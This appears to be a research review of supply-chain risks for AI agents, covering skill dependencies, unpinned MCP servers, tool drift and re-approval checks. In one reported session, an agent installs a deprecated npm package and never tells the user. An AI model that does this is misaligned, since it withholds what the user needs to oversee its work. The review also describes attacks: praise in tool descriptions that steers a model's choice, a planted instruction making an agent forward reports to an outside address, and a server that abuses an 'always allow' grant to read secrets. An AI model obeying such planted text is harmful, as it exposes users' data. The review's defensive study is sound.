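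Sellers can influence which tool a model chooses by how they describe it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise to a description, such as "world-class" and "popular", raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. In a less controlled experiment with other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the tool listed second.

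Praise in a tool's description could also lead a model to choose a tool that could not do the job. The smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, picked a tool whose numeric limit was too low in 16 per cent of trials without praise and in 51 per cent with it. In one such case, the user had a 300 MB file and the tool accepted at most 5 MB. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when the description praised it.

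Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence, but they compared 50 existing services that differ in many ways. Wang changed only the praise, so Wang's experiment is better evidence that praise can change a choice, though its main results cover only two small models.

These findings mean that a provider can change which tools an agent uses, and therefore what belongs on its dependency list, by editing a description without changing any code. As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a small model filter out unsuitable tools and the system then pick one of the rest at random. This is fairer to providers, but it would make it harder to predict which tool a particular run will use.

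### What agents declare and what their programs load

A coding agent often writes a list of dependencies itself, because the software it produces needs a manifest. In their October 2026 study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik tested how accurate these lists are. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist the same 50 programming tasks in each of four languages, for 600 projects. Claude Code then did every task twice more from a fresh start, bringing the total to 1,000 runs. The prompt required a manifest of all packages, including transitive ones, fixed to exact versions. Each project had to run on a clean system with little more than the language's own tools, and the agent had up to ten attempts to repair it.

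For each project that ran successfully, Vangala and Malik compared three lists of packages: those in the agent's first manifest, those the package manager installed, and those the program loaded when it ran. To get the third list, they ran the program under a tracer, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and so records every file it opens. They then worked out from the files' locations which packages the program had loaded.

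Declared and loaded packages matched best in Python and Java. Programs in these languages never loaded about 5 per cent of the declared packages, and the first manifest contained on average 71 per cent of the loaded packages in Python and 65 per cent in Java. In JavaScript, programs did not load about 49 per cent of the declared packages, and about 62 per cent of the packages they did load were missing from the manifest. JavaScript projects also installed on average 11.4 times as many packages as the agent had declared, mostly indirect dependencies. The JavaScript results varied widely between agents. Claude Code's programs loaded 93 per cent of the packages it had declared, while Gemini's loaded only 4 per cent.

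A trace records only the packages loaded in one run, so it misses any that the program needs in other circumstances. It also misses many C++ libraries, because they are built into the program and leave no separate file to open at run time. The C++ figures are therefore weak evidence of manifest quality. The study was also limited to small, self-contained tasks.

Claude Code never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts at a task, in any language. A security review that approved the packages in one version of a program would therefore not cover the next, even if the same agent wrote both from the same prompt. Claude Code also declared an outside package in 91.8 per cent of cases where the language's standard library could handle the task alone. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) had already found that models recommend third-party Python libraries more often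 than standard ones.

Agents working on real projects seem to specify package versions more often than models alone. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents gave a version for 75 per cent of the dependencies they added, whereas earlier research had found that models without an agent's tools did so in about 9 per cent of cases. But a manifest that gives versions for the packages it lists may still omit others.

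### Whether agents check, and whether they tell the user

Telling an agent to look up packages before installing them can fail as a safeguard, because the agent may not act on what it finds. In one session that Glow Labs reviewed, the agent checked a package on npm, received the message "This package is deprecated," installed it anyway and never told the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Help Net Security that "a lookup before install is not enough on its own." A single session cannot show how often agents ignore such notices.

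A lookup also helps least when an attacker has registered the invented name, because the lookup finds a package and the agent has no obvious reason to stop. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup shows that the package does not exist, but the installation would have failed anyway. To catch a malicious package, the agent would have to check something more specific, such as who published it and how recently.

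General warnings seem to have little effect on which tools models choose. In the exploratory part of Wang's research, a warning in the model's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. Labeling a particular tool "Sponsored" had more influence, lowering that tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five. The tests used domains where sales language had already shown large effects, so the numbers may not carry over to other kinds of tool.

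Agents respond much more reliably to errors that stop their work than to problems that don't. In Vangala and Malik's study, 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++ happened because it had assumed a system library was already installed. It repaired all 28 after seeing the error message. A deprecated package installs and runs normally, with at most a warning, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider it.

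Some dependencies are also easier for users to notice than others. A new package normally appears in a pull request as a changed line in the manifest, so a reviewer can question it even if the agent does not mention it. A server that the agent starts with `npx` adds no such line, so a user who is not reading the commands as they run depends on the agent to report it.

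## Dependencies beneath a declared tool or skill

Even if an owner registered every tool an agent chose, the list would be incomplete, because tools and skills have dependencies of their own. A single entry can also cover several components. *@skills* (2026) describes a Claude Code plugin as a directory that bundles skills with sub-agents, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. An owner who approves one plugin approves all of these and their dependencies.

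### How to find a skill's dependencies

Package scanners look mainly for manifests and lockfiles, but a skill's author may mention a dependency in the metadata at the top of the skill's file, in a sentence telling the agent to use another skill, or in a script that runs an install command. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues present SkillDepAnalyzer, a program that searches all three places.

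The analyser first reads the skill's name, version and description from its metadata. It then looks for evidence of dependencies in the metadata, instructions and scripts. It records a package if it finds an install command or manifest entry for it. If the text only mentions a package, the analyser looks the name up in the public registry, and records a dependency only if it finds an exact match and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. It keeps doubtful cases as notes, so a package that appears only in a troubleshooting tip doesn't enter the list. When a skill refers to another skill, the analyser looks for a matching repository or path, and sets aside names that it cannot match to any known skill. It records a service when the text or code points to an MCP server or another web interface.

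The analyser then repeats the search one layer down. For each package, it checks what is installed on the computer or queries the registry for what the package needs. For each skill, it runs the whole analysis again and adds the result to the first skill's list. It keeps track of the skills it has visited so that two skills that refer to each other don't cause an endless loop. It records services but not their dependencies. The output is a bill of materials that existing SBOM tools can read.

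To test the analyser, two researchers independently marked up 500 skills by hand and agreed on 1,586 dependencies. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall R (the share of real dependencies that the program reported):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The analyser had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.95. Jia and colleagues compared it with five package scanners and with the LLM DeepSeek-v4-pro, which they gave a fixed prompt.

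| Method | Packages | Skills | Services | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.58 | – | – | 0.24 |
| ScanCode | 0.49 | – | – | 0.25 |
| ORT | 0.45 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Syft | 0.43 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Cdxgen | 0.40 | – | – | 0.19 |

The last column is unfair to the scanners because they cannot record skills or services. But even on packages alone, the best scanner reached only 0.58. The LLM could find all three kinds of dependency, but it listed related items that the skill did not need and missed skills that the author had referred to only by file path. One model with one prompt is a weak test of what LLMs can do here, and a better prompt might shrink the gap.

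The analyser also scored 0.95 on 100 skills whose dependencies went three to five layers deep. The same team built the analyser and the benchmark, so an outside test might give a lower score.

### What 1.4 million skills leave undeclared

On 6 June 2026, Jia and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a catalogue of public skills on GitHub, and managed to download 1,434,046 of the 1,640,440 skills it listed. Almost all had a name and a description, but only 20.12 per cent gave a version and 11.25 per cent a licence.

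Only 1.40 per cent of the skills had a field that could list dependencies, such as `dependencies` or `requires`, yet 36.60 per cent depended directly on at least one other skill, package or service. At least 96 per cent of the skills with direct dependencies therefore had no field for declaring them. Services were the most common kind of dependency, found in 22.25 per cent of all skills, followed by packages in 15.48 per cent and other skills in 8.92 per cent.

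A smaller audit had a similar result. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) found no `dependencies` field in any of 549 skills from two public repositories. Of the 526 skills that came with extra files, only 21 mentioned the path of every extra file. Of all 549 skills, 67 contained links that led outside the skill's own folder, and a hash of the folder would not cover the linked content.

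Names do not identify skills reliably either. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73 per cent of skills shared a name with at least one other, and 99.31 per cent of the skills with shared names had different content. If a registration records only a skill's name, a reader may be unable to tell which of several skills it refers to. Installation makes this worse, because it usually copies the skill's folder into a directory that the agent reads. Claude Code users have complained that the copy keeps no record of the original repository, path or version.

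### From three skills to 1,938 components

One skill in the snapshot, `windows-95-web-designer`, names three other skills and no packages. When the analyser followed those three skills to the end, it arrived at 1,938 components, 1,754 of them packages. Jia and colleagues measure this growth by dependency amplification, the ratio of transitive dependencies to direct ones:

(1,938 − 3) / 3 = 645

Skills with high amplification tend to be coordinators. They name a few skills that do the work, and those skills name others, which install packages.

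The median skill had an amplification of 0.5, or one transitive dependency for every two direct ones. Amplification was 23 at the 90th percentile, 130.5 at the 99th, and 979 at the maximum. Someone who reviews only direct dependencies would therefore miss little in a typical skill, but would miss almost all the dependencies of a few skills.

Packages are especially easy to miss because skills often inherit them from other skills. Among skills with dependencies, 22.42 per cent acquired packages only this way. For example, 1,495 skills directly required `rimraf`, an npm package that deletes folders, and another 5,160 inherited it. Across the snapshot, skills inherited 71.87 per cent of their npm packages and 73.33 per cent of their PyPI packages, counting a package once for each skill that requires or inherits it.

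Attackers once compromised axios, a JavaScript library that 3,413 skills in the snapshot depended on. Of these, 3,345 (98.01 per cent) depended on it only through their other dependencies, so a search of the skills' own files would have found only 68. A skill that depends on axios doesn't necessarily use the compromised version, but the install instructions that Jia and colleagues inspected gave no version, so users got whichever one the registry or a local copy supplied. They also found copies of `clawhub1`, a skill already reported as malicious, in a public repository where other skills could pull it in, and they alerted the developers.

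These figures are closer to what an agent could reach (R) than to what it uses (U), because they include optional dependencies and an agent loads a skill only when it judges that the task calls for it. Someone who used the Windows 95 skill to restyle one button would probably load very few of the 1,938 components. The analyser can also add false dependencies. When it finds no exact match for a skill's name, it considers names that begin or end the same way, and a wrong match near the top would bring in another skill's whole tree. The score on deeper graphs suggests that such errors are uncommon, at least down to five layers.

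### Skills that depend on each other

Among skills with dependencies, 30.41 per cent led to at least one cycle, in which a skill depends on itself through others. A skill for investigating Microsoft Defender security alerts refers to a skill called `detection-engineering`, which has links to and from skills for other parts of the same job. A suite of Bitcoin skills contains 140 that refer to one another.

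A person who installs one skill from such a group may need all of them, and an unsafe instruction in one can reach every skill that depends on the group. Jia and colleagues suggest that registries let authors declare a group as a unit. The installer could then refuse to install the group if a required member is missing or incompatible.

### Why a pinned server kept changing

MCP servers have similar hidden dependencies, and many harnesses fetch and start these servers automatically. A typical configuration line is `npx -y @scope/server`, which names a package but no version. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories. Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5 per cent specified no version for at least one server package. The search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so the figure may not hold for agents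 in general.

Specifying an exact version pins only the server's own package. Kapner and colleagues note that controlling the packages it depends on takes a lockfile or something equivalent.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a server that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined in the company's lab. Although the server's configuration named one fixed release and nobody changed that configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and MCP's own software kit.

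1. The configuration told the AI assistant to start the server with `uvx`, a launcher for Python packages, and named the exact release.
2. On most starts, `uvx` found a ready-made environment (a folder with the server and its packages) in its cache and reused it, so nothing changed.
3. Every couple of days, `uvx` built a new environment. It fetched the release that the configuration named, so the pin worked for the server itself.
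4. It then read the server's declared dependencies and picked versions for the roughly 60 packages beneath from what PyPI offered at that moment. The server's developers had published a lockfile with a hash for every package, but `uvx` skipped it.
5. The server started with the same version number as before and different code underneath.

A lockfile normally fixes dependency versions only for the project it belongs to. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that an npm package cannot pass its lockfile on to the programs that install it. `uvx` installed the server as a package, so the versions its developers had locked had no effect on the user's computer.

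Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, which gave it many chances to pick up new code. Hijacked packages are sometimes online for only minutes or hours, but a rebuild during that time can install one. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI infected MCP-related packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and malicious code in any of their packages would have had the same access.

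Changes beneath a pin can also break a tool. Version 2.0.0 of MCP's Python SDK removed a module that older servers import. According to Zuplo's *ModuleNotFoundError*, the new version is often installed through an indirect dependency that accepts any release from 1.0.0 upwards. The server then stops during startup, and the user sees a message such as "Connection closed".

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry, either on every launch or on each install or build. Lagermann said every administrator he had talked to was using at least one such server, though this is only an informal impression.

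In large projects, pinning direct dependencies to exact versions may even increase exposure to malicious updates. He et al. simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months with and without such pins. Pinning increased exposure in projects with 498 or more dependencies in total, which made up 26 per cent of the GitHub repositories they studied. They attribute this to the way npm resolves dependencies. It tries to share one version of a package among everything that needs it, and exact pins probably make sharing harder, which leaves more versions of more packages in the tree. Corelight's server, with 69 packages, is well below the 498-dependency threshold.

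### Lockfiles for servers

Corelight's solution was to freeze five servers. It pinned each one to a commit (one exact state of the source code), installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, launched the installed copy directly instead of through `uvx`, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched those from installation day every time. The test was small, but the result is expected, since starting a frozen server no longer involves choosing packages.

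Some easier measures pin only part of the dependency tree. *mcp lock*, a small open-source tool, finds the MCP configurations on a computer and records the exact version and hash of each server's npm package. A later check fails if any of them has changed. The tool skips servers from PyPI as "not lockable", so it would not have covered Corelight's server. It also records only each server's own package, and Corelight's changes were in the layers below.

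Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific Git commit, which identifies the server's source code. But two builds of the same commit can contain different packages if they do not use a lockfile. A user can avoid this by pinning the digest of the finished image, a hash that covers the server and the packages built into it.

Tools that lock MCP servers also have to find them first. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2 per cent of applications that use MCP list their servers in a configuration file, but the most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7 per cent of the repositories with such a file. MCP has no standard file name that tools can rely on, as npm's tools rely on `package.json`.

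### Lockfiles for skills

Zhu and Wang give a hypothetical example of why a skill needs more than a hash of its own folder. A user approves a skill that pays invoices, which relies on a helper skill to make bank transfers. The invoice skill's folder and signature stay the same, but the helper moves from version 2.1 to 2.2, which changes the payment recipient.

SkillFortify, a tool by Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, produces a lockfile that would catch this if the invoice skill declared its helper. Bhardwaj defines the lockfile as

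L = (I, H, M)

where I is a set of skills with one exact version each, H gives a hash for each of them, and M holds information such as the date and the permissions that the user allows. To choose I, the tool writes the problem as a set of logical conditions. It may select at most one version of each skill, every dependency of a selected skill must have a selected version in the right range, and no selected skill may need a permission that the user has not allowed. A solver then finds a selection that meets all the conditions or reports that none exists. In Bhardwaj's example, a skill called `json-formatter` needs `file-manager` 2.0.0 or later, and the lockfile fixes version 2.1.0.

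Whenever somebody installs skill s at version v from the lockfile, the tool computes the hash again and checks that

sha256(content(s, v)) = H(s, v)

A mismatch means somebody has changed either the skill or the lockfile. Bhardwaj generated a lockfile twice for each of ten configurations with 3 to 50 skills, and the two files were identical every time. Teams that keep the lockfile with their code can therefore treat any difference between two versions of the file as a real change.

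The design doesn't fit most existing skills well because it needs skills to declare their dependencies, and few do. Its entries list the other skills a skill needs but have no field for npm or PyPI packages, which make up most of the hidden components in the Windows 95 example. For an MCP server, SkillFortify reads the configuration file, so the hash would presumably have stayed the same through all 15 of Corelight's package sets. SkillFortify also stops with an error if it finds a dependency cycle. If skills began to declare everything they refer to, about three in ten of those with dependencies could hit this error.

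Zhu and Wang offer a way to handle cycles. They treat each group X of mutually dependent items as one unit and give it a single hash,

h(X) = H(sorted hashes of the members, sorted hashes of the links between them)

where H is an ordinary hash function. Sorting makes the result independent of the order in which a program discovers the members. They then combine the groups and the links between groups into one hash for the entire tree, so any change to a recorded component or link produces a different hash. The links matter because a plain list would be the same whether a skill calls a package directly or only through a helper with restricted permissions. So far they have tested the design on 40 prepared cases and a mathematical model, and not with working agents.

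Jia and colleagues recommend that skill lockfiles also record each dependency's source repository and path, which SkillFortify's format omits. Because so many skills share names, a user may need this information to fetch the right one. It could also help against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes something under a name a company uses internally. SkillFortify's scanner caught none of the eight examples of this attack in Bhardwaj's benchmark, because a scanner cannot detect it without a list of the legitimate names.

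### Frozen code ages

A frozen server does not receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), which studies Java packages, uses the term "stale pin" for software that stays on an old version although a newer one exists. Updating can be a difficult choice, because a new version may fix a vulnerability but also break the program.

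A lockfile also records packages as they were when someone created the file, so a package that was already malicious will pass every later hash check.

Somebody therefore has to review the locked versions regularly. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night, updates any affected server the next morning, and logs the changes. This seems a reasonable compromise. A server changes only when its maintainer decides to update it, so it is likely to avoid installing a hijacked release that disappears within hours, while a known flaw stays in place for about a day. But this takes steady work, and a company with dozens of servers from different developers would need to do it for each one or trust the developers to do so.

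He and colleagues propose moving some of this work to the developers of widely used packages. In their simulation, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of malicious updates by nearly 30 per cent. If npm also let packages pass their whole locked dependency tree to the programs that install them, the reduction could reach 75 per cent. A similar feature in `uvx` would have kept Corelight's server on the versions its developers had locked.

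### What a lockfile cannot cover

A lockfile can pin only what the user has a copy of. It cannot pin a remote service, because the operator can install new code or change a tool's description or schema while the address stays the same. Services were the most common kind of direct dependency in Jia and colleagues' snapshot. Even Corelight's frozen servers depended on the firewall and other systems they connected to.

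Users cannot normally inspect the packages behind a remote server either. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, tested running servers directly because registry data does not reliably indicate how secure they are in operation.

Remote services can also stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of working remote MCP servers fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent over 12 weeks. The study attributes most of the decline to deployments that failed after the servers' operators made changes. A lockfile on the agent's side would not have prevented these losses.

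A lockfile can at most record the service's address and mark it as an open entry. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, a company can also refuse any service that cannot prove which version it is running. They apply a similar rule to anything a skill loads while running, such as a helper that the agent downloads by following the skill's instructions. Either the lockfile must list the helper in advance, or the skill must run inside a pinned container that limits what it can load.

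## Tools that change after they are approved

Drift is a change in a component after someone has approved it. Because of drift, a list of tools can be accurate when an owner approves it and wrong a week later, even though nobody has edited the list. A list that records only names does not reveal drift.

Suppose the travel agent's owner has now added the fare tool to the registration. The tool takes two cities and a date, and returns prices. Four things about it can change while its name stays the same.

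| What changes | Example | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The operator adds "always call this tool before booking" | Anyone who kept the approved text |
| Argument schema | The tool accepts a new argument, a web address to which it sends the results | Anyone who kept the approved schema |
| Network address | The name now leads to another company's host | Anyone who kept the approved address |
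| Behaviour | The tool stops returning one airline's fares | Only someone who tests the tool or can read its code |

A new description can change which tool the model picks, and the other changes affect what a call can contain, where it goes and what comes back.

### How often servers change

Most tool changes are ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent. Servers also tended to gain tools over time, and the tools tended to gain arguments and longer descriptions.

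Even non-malicious changes to tools can make an agent less useful. The researchers had an LLM make similar changes to 123 working servers, because many real old versions no longer ran, and tested 12 models on 201 tasks before and after the changes. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools or arguments had almost no effect.

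Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured change across the official MCP registry, the public directory where developers list their servers. The August 2026 snapshot contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and network addresses with those of the next. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1 per cent had changed at least one of these, and 40.6 per cent had made a silent change, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Kraishan also found that 370 servers (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host under the same name.

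The 40.6 per cent probably includes a lot of harmless editing, because any rewritten description counts as a silent change and 36.4 per cent of the servers had rewritten theirs. But none of the registry's 72,606 version records lists a server's tools or their schemas, so a server could replace every tool it offers without adding to any of these figures.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, which suggests that many developers publish a server and correct the entry within hours. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of at least one serious weakness in a scan of their code. Kraishan's scanner looked for suspicious patterns, and only 56 per cent of its findings in a hand-checked sample were correct. This does not mean that one problem causes the other; Kraishan attributes both to careless maintenance.

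Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days and found that three-quarters of the servers never changed their entries. Kraishan's 51.1 per cent applies only to servers with several versions, and equals 21 per cent of all 21,643 servers. That is close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's panel, although the two studies covered different periods and compared slightly different fields.

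### Which servers to check again

Bharti's panel gives a better estimate of how long a review stays current. On a typical day, about 1.5 per cent of entries changed. If each change had affected a different server, 36 per cent of servers would have changed within 30 days, but only 11.9 per cent did. The most active 5 per cent of servers accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

A security team with limited time might therefore recheck the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this plan by ranking servers on their changes in an early period and counting how many later changes the ranking would have caught. Rechecking the top 5 per cent would have caught only about 20 per cent of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed. The share falls to about 10 per cent when servers that joined after the ranking are included.

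The plan fails even though past changes predict future ones. Among servers present throughout, 13.8 per cent of those whose description was rewritten in the first half of the period had it rewritten again in the second, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. But only 5 per cent of servers had an earlier rewrite to rank by, so the order of the rest of the list is arbitrary. New servers are also the most likely to change, and they have no history. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate of changes of any kind to a server's entry fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

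Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking a server as soon as the hash no longer matches. This would take about 39 checks a day across the registry. Regularly checking every server would cover new servers and anything the hash comparison misses, and would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly or 630 if done monthly.

Bharti, who runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, applied the same test to its results. Of 18,543 current verdicts, 747 referred to text that the registry no longer published. About half of these had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Anyone who rechecks servers therefore has to make sure the check uses the current text.

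These findings cover the registry's short descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters, but not the longer tool descriptions that servers send to the model. A server could change its tools every week without editing its registry entry, so the stable three-quarters may still need checking.

### Addresses that change hands

Kraishan thinks most of the 370 servers that moved to a new host did so as routine migrations. But neither the registry nor the harness can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify existing users of the move. Kraishan suggests that harnesses store the host when a user first connects and report any later change.

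A stored host name would not help if the name gets a new owner. The security vendor Ox Security examined 5,095 host names of MCP servers from three public registries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, more than 2 per cent no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Anyone who bought one could run a server at an address that agents already trust, without any change to the registry entry or the harness's configuration.

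### Compatible updates that give an agent more power

Schema changes are easy to detect, but deciding which ones need a person's attention is harder. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) starts from a real update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server that can run commands for an agent. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command.

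An update to a tool that runs commands might let the agent choose the shell. Every old call still works, so developers would call the update backward compatible. But the owner may have assumed a single shell when writing a rule about which commands the agent can run. Once the agent can choose the shell, that rule no longer determines what can run, so the update gives the agent authority the owner never considered.

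Let [S] be the set of all calls that the old schema S accepts, and [S′] the set that the new schema S′ accepts. The update is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

so that every old call remains valid. To examine authority, Ameur and colleagues look only at K, the arguments whose values decide what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how it runs. A target project or a web address for results belongs in K, and a limit on the number of search results doesn't. They write π_K[S] for the combinations of values that these arguments can take in calls that S accepts. An update is non-amplifying, meaning that it adds no authority, if

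π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Compatibility requires the new schema to accept everything the old one did, while non-amplification requires it to accept no new values for the arguments that matter.

For `shell`, the old schema only allowed the agent to leave the argument out and let the server decide. Ameur and colleagues write this as ⊥, so π_shell[S] = {⊥}. The new schema allows ⊥ and every possible text. This set is larger, so the update amplifies. An update can also fail the first test and pass the second. For example, if a developer makes an optional argument required, some old calls stop working, but the agent can't do anything new.

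Someone has to decide which arguments belong in K, and a malicious server could give a dangerous argument a harmless name. SchemaCaps therefore treats every argument as carrying authority unless the owner marks it as harmless. Ameur and colleagues also tried a program that sorts arguments by name. About a quarter of the arguments it flagged as carrying authority did not, and it missed at least 40 per cent of those that did.

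### The re-approval rule

When a server publishes a new definition of an approved tool, SchemaCaps goes through these checks:

1. It suspends the tool if the server's identity has changed, if the owner's list now marks as harmless an argument that it did not mark so before, or if the server withdraws an assurance, for example that the tool only reads data.
2. If the schema is identical, the approval stands. A new description alone does not trigger a question.
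3. If the old schema ties arguments together, for instance by requiring either an ID or a file path, SchemaCaps can't check them one at a time, so it suspends the tool.
4. It then compares each argument that the owner hasn't marked as harmless. It suspends the tool if the argument is new, has become optional, has a different default or accepts values that the old schema rejected. It does the same if the tool starts to accept arguments that its schema doesn't name.
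5. If none of these applies, the approval carries over to the new schema, and SchemaCaps adds a signed record of the decision.

A suspended tool disappears from the model's list until the owner approves the new version, sets tighter limits on it or refuses it. The check on unnamed arguments prevents a two-step trick in which one release lets the tool accept any extra argument and the next names the one the attacker wanted. Ameur and colleagues proved that a series of automatic steps adds no authority if each step adds none. The proof relies on the program comparing schemas correctly, which they tested but did not prove. On an artificial benchmark, an earlier version of the rule let through 27 of 330 changes that added authority, and the corrected version let through none.

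### How many questions each rule asks

Ameur and colleagues compared the rule with simpler ones on 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to the schemas of existing tools between successive releases. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument. Human annotators judged that at least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that carried real authority. These changes came from a handful of servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

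| Rule | Re-approvals | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Changes in behaviour behind an identical definition |
| Pin the argument schema | 1,197 | Changes in behaviour behind an identical schema; all changes of description |
| Ask only if old calls might fail | 617 | Changes in behaviour behind a compatible schema; all changes of description; 412 compatible updates that widen an argument |
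| SchemaCaps, with no arguments marked as harmless | 645 | Changes in behaviour behind an identical or narrower schema; all changes of description |

Pinning the whole definition is the safest of the four, but 807 of the 2,004 questions it raised concerned only a new description or title. Some of those changes could matter, since a new description can contain instructions for the model. An owner who uses SchemaCaps would need a separate check for them.

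The compatibility rule and SchemaCaps trigger nearly the same number of approval requests, but for different updates. SchemaCaps keeps the existing approval in well over half of the 617 cases where the compatibility rule would require a new one, because those updates give the agent no extra freedom. It instead requires a new approval for the 412 compatible updates that do give the agent extra freedom. All the rules would also require approval for the 907 new tools that servers added during the period.

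SchemaCaps also generates some unnecessary questions. In the artificial benchmark, it produced questions about 46 per cent of the changes that added no authority. Nobody has yet tested how many of the 645 questions a real owner would consider pointless.

Ameur and colleagues tested whether the rules stop an attack on an agent using a server that sends reports. An update to the tool made it possible to send reports to an outside address, and a planted instruction told the agent to forward them there. The attack succeeded under the compatibility rule and failed under pinning and SchemaCaps. The "agent" was a script that always obeyed the instruction, which is enough to test the rules but can't show how often a real model would obey. When the researchers changed the tool's behaviour but not its schema, the attack succeeded under every rule.

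Most current products do not check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, software kits and scanners in September 2026. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for new approval when a tool's schema widened, and the documentation of the other two describes no such check. In Microsoft's VS Code editor, approval is tied to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so it remains valid after any change to the schema. Vercel's software kit can detect changes, but only if the developer turns this on.

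A broad approval can be exploited even if the tool is never updated. Ox Security tested Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5, and a malicious server that requested access to a harmless file. After the user chose "always allow", the server could read a file of secret settings without another prompt. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic described this as the permission's documented behaviour.

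### Different behaviour behind the same interface

*ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes checking each call against an approved contract and gives an example of what such contracts miss. A tool may keep its name, schema and read-only label while the program behind it starts writing records, and the call would still pass.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found cases like this in real releases. One version of a server for Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, treated one argument as a command option and created a file. The next version rejected the same call, although both presented the tool to the model in the same way. One release of DBHub, a database server, changed data while in read-only mode, and a later release blocked such changes. In both cases the newer version was safer, so the danger would come from going back to the old one, as an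 operator might after a faulty update.

Tools can also change while a call is waiting. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, a model wrote a call without naming a recipient, because the tool's definition gave a safe default. While the call waited for the user's permission, the researchers replaced the tool with a version that had a different default. All 12 waiting calls used the new default, although neither the model nor the call had changed.

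If a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. When Kim and Kang ran both versions behind one address, every name-only call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. Calls that explicitly asked for a private repository were safe on either version. Writing out important arguments is therefore an easy way to protect against changed defaults, but it does not help if a tool ignores its arguments.

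### Testing a tool by calling it

If a tool's definition doesn't reveal a change, the remaining option is to call the tool and examine what it returns. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with repeated test calls, or probes.

When the owner approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid calls from its schema, including boundary values and calls with and without optional arguments. It stores the responses, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID repeats some of these calls, chosen at random, and compares the new responses with the stored ones. Each pair gets a difference d between 0 (identical) and 1 (entirely different), and the average over m probes is

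Δ = (1/m) Σ d(new responseᵢ, stored responseᵢ)

If Δ is too high, ProbeID refuses the tool. The limit is the amount by which the tool normally differs from itself, plus an allowance for the chance involved in choosing probes:

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2m )

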